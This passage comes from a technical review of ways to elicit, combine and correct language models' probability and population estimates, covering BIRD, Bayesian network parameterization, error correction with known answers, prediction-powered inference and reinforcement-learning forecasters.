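BIRD's score is almost double that of direct questioning. Without any fitting, BIRD scored 0.568, so nearly all of the improvement came from listing factors and identifying which outcome each one supports. GPT-4 also did far better when given both conditions at once. This suggests that direct questioning did poorly largely because it produced inconsistent numbers for conditions presented separately, rather than because the model couldn't tell which condition was stronger.

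The test scores only the order of BIRD's estimates, so it can't show whether events that BIRD puts at 86% happen 86% of the time. When Feng and colleagues used BIRD to choose between two outcomes, the gains were much smaller. On three datasets, BIRD with Llama 3.1 was 1.5 to 1.7 percentage points more accurate than reasoning and voting. With Llama 2, it was 2.4 points better on one dataset and 2.8 and 4.8 points worse on the other two. Both models are old. Filbry and colleagues found that BED-LLM, another program that combines a model's small judgments, lost its consistent advantage with current reasoning models, and the same may be true of BIRD.

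### Filling in a Bayesian network

A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables, with arrows from each variable to those that directly depend on it. Each variable has a table that gives its probabilities for every combination of values of the variables pointing to it. A yes/no variable with three yes/no causes needs eight probabilities. Once the tables are complete, a program can calculate the probability of any variable's value given the values of any others.

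In *Extracting Probabilistic Knowledge from Large Language Models for Bayesian Network Parameterization*, Nafar, Venable and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could fill in the tables. They gave GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 the diagrams of 80 published networks, on subjects from healthcare to finance, without the numbers. The researchers either asked for a whole distribution at once or asked for each value's probability in a separate prompt and rescaled the answers to sum to 100%.

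The models' probability tables were closer to the published ones than random distributions, uniform distributions, or tables based on next-token probabilities were. This comparison covers only the individual tables, so it doesn't show whether a completed network answers questions better than the model does when asked directly. The published tables are also an imperfect standard, because researchers often rely on expert judgment where data are scarce and because some of the papers may have been in the models' training data.

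Nafar and colleagues then combined the models' estimates with data by counting each estimate as a number of extra cases, as in the earlier example of a prior and five weights. Suppose a model estimates that 20% of smokers develop a certain disease, and 3 of 5 smokers in a small sample have developed it. If the model's estimate counts as ten cases, the combined estimate is (2 + 3)/(10 + 5) = 33%. The combined estimates were consistently better than the models' estimates alone, and better than estimates that combined the same data with an even distribution. Some benefit remained even with large samples.

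### Parts, weights and overlap

In the tests by Wolf and colleagues and Nafar and colleagues, the parts came from outside the model. In Xia's method and BIRD, the model chose the parts, with different results. BIRD's brainstorming stage seemed to matter, since accuracy fell by about 4 points when the model listed factors without first writing out situations. It may help that BIRD needs only factors that favor one outcome or the other, while Xia's method needs a good percentage for every pair of variables.

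Splitting a question into finer parts does not always improve the estimate, because a model may know much less about a very narrow group than about the population as a whole. To estimate how many people live alone, splitting by age makes sense because the model probably knows how age and living alone are related, but splitting by month of birth would add questions without adding information. For opinions, splitting by values may work better than splitting by demographic traits. In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues built personas from combinations of values that real survey respondents held, and reduced the error across countries.

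The weights matter most when the groups' rates differ a lot. With two groups, an error in their shares shifts the total by that error times the difference between their rates. In the example of people living alone, where the true rates are 12% and 32%, overstating the share of older adults by 10 points adds only 2 points to the total. If the rates were 1% and 60%, the same mistake would add almost 6 points. For a real population, a census usually supplies the weights, so a model doesn't need to estimate them. In a forecast, the weights are guesses too. In Potash's test, in the cases where DeepSeek's sum and direct answer disagreed most, its weights were further off than its conditional probabilities.

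The traits that define groups don't have to be independent for the groups to be added up, but each group's weight has to reflect how the traits overlap. Suppose 25% of adults are 65 or over, and 28% of those older adults have a degree, compared with 40% of all adults. Older graduates are then 7% of adults. Multiplying 25% by 40% would wrongly give 10%, because it assumes that older adults are as likely as other adults to have a degree.

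BIRD's formula relies on the facts being independent. If "next to a busy highway" and "heavy traffic nearby" each raise the chance of a good site to 75%, the formula combines them into 90%, even though they are nearly the same fact. Fitting the numbers to the model's judgments about whole combinations of facts can correct some of this double counting. The formula also starts from even odds, so it would ignore the base rate of a rare disease.

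## Correcting estimates with known answers

Known answers can correct a model's estimates, as well as widen its intervals, as in conformal prediction, or fit a readout to its hidden states. The simplest corrections need a handful of known answers, while the most demanding retrain the model and need thousands.

### Subtracting the average error

Suppose someone wants to know how common a condition is and has true rates for five similar conditions:

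| Condition | Model's estimate | True rate | Error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12% | 18% | −6 |
| B | 20% | 27% | −7 |
| C | 31% | 36% | −5 |
| D | 8% | 15% | −7 |
| E | 24% | 29% | −5 |

The average error is −6 points. If the model estimates 15% for a new condition, the corrected estimate is 21%.

Five known answers are enough here because the errors are nearly equal. Errors usually vary more, which makes the bias harder to measure. If their standard deviation is σ, the average of n errors has a standard error of σ/√n. Subtracting that average from new estimates helps on average only if the true bias is larger than the standard error. With σ = 8 points and five known answers, the bias would have to exceed 3.6 points.

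Now suppose the same model overestimates rates of home ownership by 6 points. If someone pools five answers from each topic, the average error is zero and the correction does nothing, although every estimate is still off by about 6 points. Applying the health correction to home ownership would double the error to 12 points. Opposite biases like these are plausible, given the contrast between OpenEstimate's results and those of Hobor and colleagues. Correcting each topic separately solves the problem, but only for topics with known answers.

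A constant shift also fails near 0% and 100%, where it would turn 97% into 103%. A common alternative is a curve based on log odds:

ln(corrected odds) = a + b × ln(stated odds)

If a model estimates 20% when the truth is 10%, and 80% when the truth is 90%, then a = 0 and b is about 1.6, and the curve changes an estimate of 30% to 21%. When b is positive, the curve keeps the estimates in the same order, so it can't fix a bad ranking. It suits models like those in Cruz and colleagues' census test, which ranked people well but gave poor percentages.

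### Matching the opinions of groups

*Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues, 2025) fitted correction curves to opinion surveys. Each curve converts the share a model gives an answer into an estimate of the share of people who chose it, and the estimates are then rescaled to sum to 100%. Across 15 models and 92 questions from three surveys, the correction improved the match to human answers in 94.8% of settings, by 16.3% on average. Between one and ten known answer distributions were often enough.

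Correction helped most when the original estimates were poor. On a scale where 100 is a perfect match, it raised the average score of five main models from 64.0 to 84.6 when the estimates came from counting five sampled replies, but only from 80.1 to 85.1 when the models stated percentages.

Some of the gain may not come from the models' estimates. On the World Values Survey, with prompts that did not describe a group, 9 of 15 corrected results scored exactly 80.3, although their original scores ranged from 46.5 to 75.3. The most likely explanation is that the fitted curves were flat, so they gave every answer an equal share regardless of the model's estimate, a pattern that can be learned from very few examples.

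When groups have different biases, correcting them all with one curve can improve the estimates for some and worsen them for others. On a survey about science and health, the correction raised Llama 3.2 90B's score for Western Africa from 81.0 to 91.6 but lowered its score for Australia and New Zealand from 94.7 to 83.5. Each group had only four to six test examples, so the exact figures are uncertain. Kambhatla and colleagues tested the curves on new questions from the same surveys, so their results don't show whether a curve fitted to one survey would work on another.

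### Learning from all the repeated answers

Averaging a model's repeated answers can discard useful information. On a five-point scale, the sets 3, 3, 3, 3 and 1, 5, 1, 5 both average 3, but the second may indicate a divisive question on which the model tends to make a different kind of error. Jiang and Liu (2026), in *LLM human response alignment via multi-sample debiasing*, therefore trained a correction on the full set of answers.

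They used three benchmarks: Twin-2K-500, a survey of 2,058 Americans; OpinionQA, which comes from Pew Research polls; and EEDI, which contains pupils' answers to multiple-choice maths questions. For each question, GPT-4o answered as 50 different people. A small neural network received those answers and a numerical summary of the question's text, and learned to predict the average human answer. The table shows its errors on new questions, in hundredths of a step on the answer scale:

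| Method | Twin-2K-500 | OpinionQA | EEDI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's average, uncorrected | 62.0 | 62.1 | 61.7 |
| Network without GPT-4o's answers | 67.4 | 46.8 | 38.4 |
| Network with GPT-4o's average | 57.2 | 35.5 | 30.7 |
| Network with all 50 answers | 34.7 | 30.5 | 25.6 |

Using all 50 answers cut the uncorrected error by 44% on Twin-2K-500 and by more than half on OpinionQA and EEDI. But on OpinionQA and EEDI, the network achieved much of this improvement without GPT-4o's answers. The paper's largest improvement was a 71% cut in error, from 34.5 to 10.1, when predicting how particular groups of pupils would answer the EEDI questions, but a network without any language model's answers reached 10.5. EEDI is also an odd test of averages, because option 3 in a multiple-choice question isn't "more" than option 2.

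A better model can make the correction unnecessary. On Twin-2K-500, GLM-4.7's error without correction was 34.7, the same as GPT-4o's after correction. Correcting GLM-4.7 raised its error to 36.8.

In theory, an ideal predictor can't do worse with all the answers than with their average, since it could calculate the average itself. A network trained on only a few hundred questions can do worse. When Jiang and Liu gave their network 400 answers from eight models instead of 50 from GPT-4o, its error on OpinionQA rose from 30.5 to 40.9. They split each benchmark's questions at random for training and testing, so the results don't show how the correction would perform on a different survey.

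### Checking a random sample

Someone who needs only an average over many cases doesn't have to correct each estimate. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, measure a model's average error on a small checked sample and subtract it from the model's overall average:

corrected mean = (1/N) Σ f(x̃ᵢ) − (1/n) Σ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)

The first term is the model's average estimate for N unchecked cases. The second is its average error on n checked cases, where yᵢ is the true value. The 95% interval is

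corrected mean ± 1.96 × √(σ²ₑ/n + σ²ₘ/N)

where σₑ is the standard deviation of the model's errors and σₘ is that of its estimates.

Suppose a hospital has notes on 10,000 patients but no record of their weights. A model estimates each patient's weight from the notes, with an average of 84 kg. Staff then weigh another 100 patients, chosen at random from the same population, and find that the model's estimates for them are 6 kg too high on average. The corrected mean is 84 − 6 = 78 kg. If the errors have a standard deviation of 8 kg and the estimates one of 18 kg, the interval is

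78 ± 1.96 × √(64/100 + 324/10,000) = 78 ± 1.6 kg

If actual weights have a standard deviation of 20 kg, the 100 measurements alone would give an interval of ±3.9 kg. Matching the combined method's precision without the model would take almost 600 measurements. The 6 kg bias does not affect the combined estimate because it shifts both terms equally and cancels out.

A model with erratic errors can still make the result less precise. If the errors had a standard deviation of 25 kg, the interval would widen to ±4.9 kg, and the hospital would do better to ignore the model. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a version that multiplies every model estimate by a weight λ. The result is unbiased for any fixed λ, and the best λ makes it at least as precise as the checked sample alone. Here the best λ would be about 0.15, which would bring the interval back to ±3.9 kg.

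Economists use the same idea when a model labels documents for them. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025), in *Large Language Models*, tested it on bills from the US Congress that trained people had already sorted by topic. The aim was to measure relationships such as how a bill's topic relates to its sponsor's party. Each simulation drew 5,000 bills, labeled them with models from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5-mini, and revealed the human labels for 250 of them.

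Using the models' labels without correction often gave substantially biased results, and the 95% intervals often contained the true value far less than 95% of the time. After correction, the intervals contained it about 95% of the time, and the estimates were more precise on average than those from the 250 human labels alone. Samples of 125 gave similar results. In a separate test on financial news, changing the model or the prompt could reverse the direction of an uncorrected result. Correcting with a checked sample removes that danger because the result then estimates the same true value whichever model and prompt are used.

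Researchers can also use known answers to fine-tune the model before the correction, but they should use different answers for the correction itself. A model usually makes smaller errors on cases it has trained on, so those cases would understate its bias. *Fine-Tune, Then Rectify* (2025) divides the known answers between the two steps and calculates how many to use for each.

The standard method requires the checked and unchecked cases to come from the same population. If staff weigh only patients who can stand, the correction may be wrong for everyone else, no matter how many patients they weigh. Each additional hospital needs its own sample. The method also can't correct a single estimate, such as a model's guess at a national average, because there are no individual cases to check.

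### Training a model to give finer probabilities

Training the model itself takes more data. Earlier work fine-tuned models on published survey results, but Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Always Tell Me The Odds*, wanted a model that could estimate the probability of almost any statement given a context. They combined three kinds of training data:

- People's own estimates of how likely a statement is.
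- Estimates from four open models. Where these disagreed strongly, another model rated the reasoning behind each estimate, and the better-rated ones counted for more.
- Pairs of statements for which only the order is known, such as a likely and an unlikely end to a story.

The model divides the scale from 0% to 100% into as many as 100 bins, each with its own token. Its estimate is the average of the bins' values, weighted by their next-token probabilities. If there are ten bins and the model gives 30% to the bin centered on 65%, 50% to the one at 75% and 20% to the one at 85%, the estimate is

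0.3 × 65 + 0.5 × 75 + 0.2 × 85 = 74%

Stated probabilities tend to cluster at a few round numbers, and this method avoids that. In training, each known probability becomes a narrow bell curve over the bins, so 71% and 78% have different targets even if they fall in the same bin.

The table compares a trained Qwen 2.5 14B with the better of two prompted models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. The decimals are rank correlations and the percentages are accuracy:

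| Test | Same dataset used in training? | Best prompted model | Trained on human estimates only | Trained on all three kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People's probability estimates (UNLI) | Yes | 0.699 | 0.813 | 0.812 |
| Likeliest continuation (HellaSwag) | Yes | 75.4% | 75.3% | 95.7% |
| Whether an indirect reply means yes (Circa) | No | 0.734 | 0.536 | 0.747 |
| Likelihood of rewritten science statements (EntailmentBank) | No | 0.783 | 0.735 | 0.787 |
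| Likelier effect of a cause (COPA) | No | 87.7% | 86.5% | 89.3% |

The fully trained model beat both prompted models on 13 of 14 tests, but several of its largest gains were on datasets it had trained on. On the three unfamiliar datasets in the table, it was only slightly ahead, and a model trained only on human estimates did worse than prompting. The broader training data therefore seems to have helped mainly by preventing that loss. None of the tests compares the model's probabilities with real frequencies.

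### Rewarding forecasts after the event

Forecasting questions that have already resolved can be used to train a model with reinforcement learning. The model writes several forecasts for each question, and each forecast gets a reward based on what happened, usually the negative Brier score. Training then makes the higher-scoring forecasts more likely.

Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket and 100,000 generated ones. They tested it on 1,265 later Polymarket questions:

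| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| Trained model, seven runs combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket price | 0.151 | 0.043 |

The trained model beat o1, a much larger model, but remained well behind the market.

A standard training method can ruin calibration because it divides the rewards for each question by their standard deviation. With the Brier score, calibration depends on the size of the reward gaps, which this division removes. Suppose an event has a 10% chance, and the model's forecasts vary between 9% and 11%. If the event doesn't happen, the lower forecast scores better by 0.004. If it happens, the higher one scores better by 0.036. The event is nine times as likely not to happen, but the gap is nine times as large when it does, so the two effects balance and the forecasts stay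 near 10%. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the gaps equal. Training then lowers the forecasts nine times for each time it raises them by the same amount, and they drift towards zero.

Turtel and colleagues found that with the division, 39.3% of forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0 or 1. Without it, only 7.9% were that extreme, but some replies mixed languages or turned into gibberish, so they had to add further safeguards.

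Later projects produced larger gains. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) improved Qwen3-32B's Brier score by 27% and halved its calibration error. The improved model beat a Qwen model seven times its size, including on questions from Metaculus.

In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) turned about 248,000 news articles into 52,183 questions with short answers, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister. When they trained a model on these questions, rewarding only correct answers hurt its calibration. Using only the Brier score as the reward discouraged the model from exploring answers to hard questions, since a wrong answer given with 0% confidence receives no penalty. They therefore combined the two rewards. Their 8-billion-parameter model matched much larger ones on questions from news outlets it had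 not trained on, and its calibration also improved on unrelated benchmarks.

However, the same recipe worked less well when the model had to find its own evidence. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, tried it on GLM-4.5-Air and compared it with their own method, which also trains the model to search for news and to forecast each event on several dates. They trained on 1,028 resolved Polymarket events. The scores below use the version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 2:

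| Forecaster | Forecast-Dojo (same source as training) | FutureX (different benchmark) |
|---|---|---|
| Even split across the options | 0.771 | 0.680 |
| GLM-4.5-Air before training | 0.731 | 0.612 |
| Trained with the recipe of Chandak and colleagues | 0.765 | 0.583 |
| Trained with AlphaBet | 0.626 | 0.528 |

Chandak and colleagues give the model the articles during training. Ye and colleagues suggest that this is why the trained model searched less than the untrained one and did worse on Forecast-Dojo. AlphaBet's gains carried over to FutureX, but on Forecast-Dojo the human crowd still typically gave the actual outcome about 1.5 times as much probability as AlphaBet did.

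To find the source of the improvement, Ye and colleagues had the trained and untrained models forecast from the same articles, and the trained model's score was better by about 0.06. Articles that the trained model had found improved a given model's forecasts by only 0.011 to 0.016, so most of the gain came from turning evidence into probabilities better. Without articles, training improved the score from 0.801 to 0.765, which is barely better than an even split.

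That last result is the closest to estimating from memory, and it gives little reason to expect better estimates of obscure averages. The training questions are also quite different from questions about such averages. Polymarket questions have a fixed list of possible outcomes, and Chandak and colleagues removed every question with a numerical answer. Even for forecasting, Xu et al. (2026) note in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* that nobody had tested Chandak and colleagues' model in expert tournaments or with real money.
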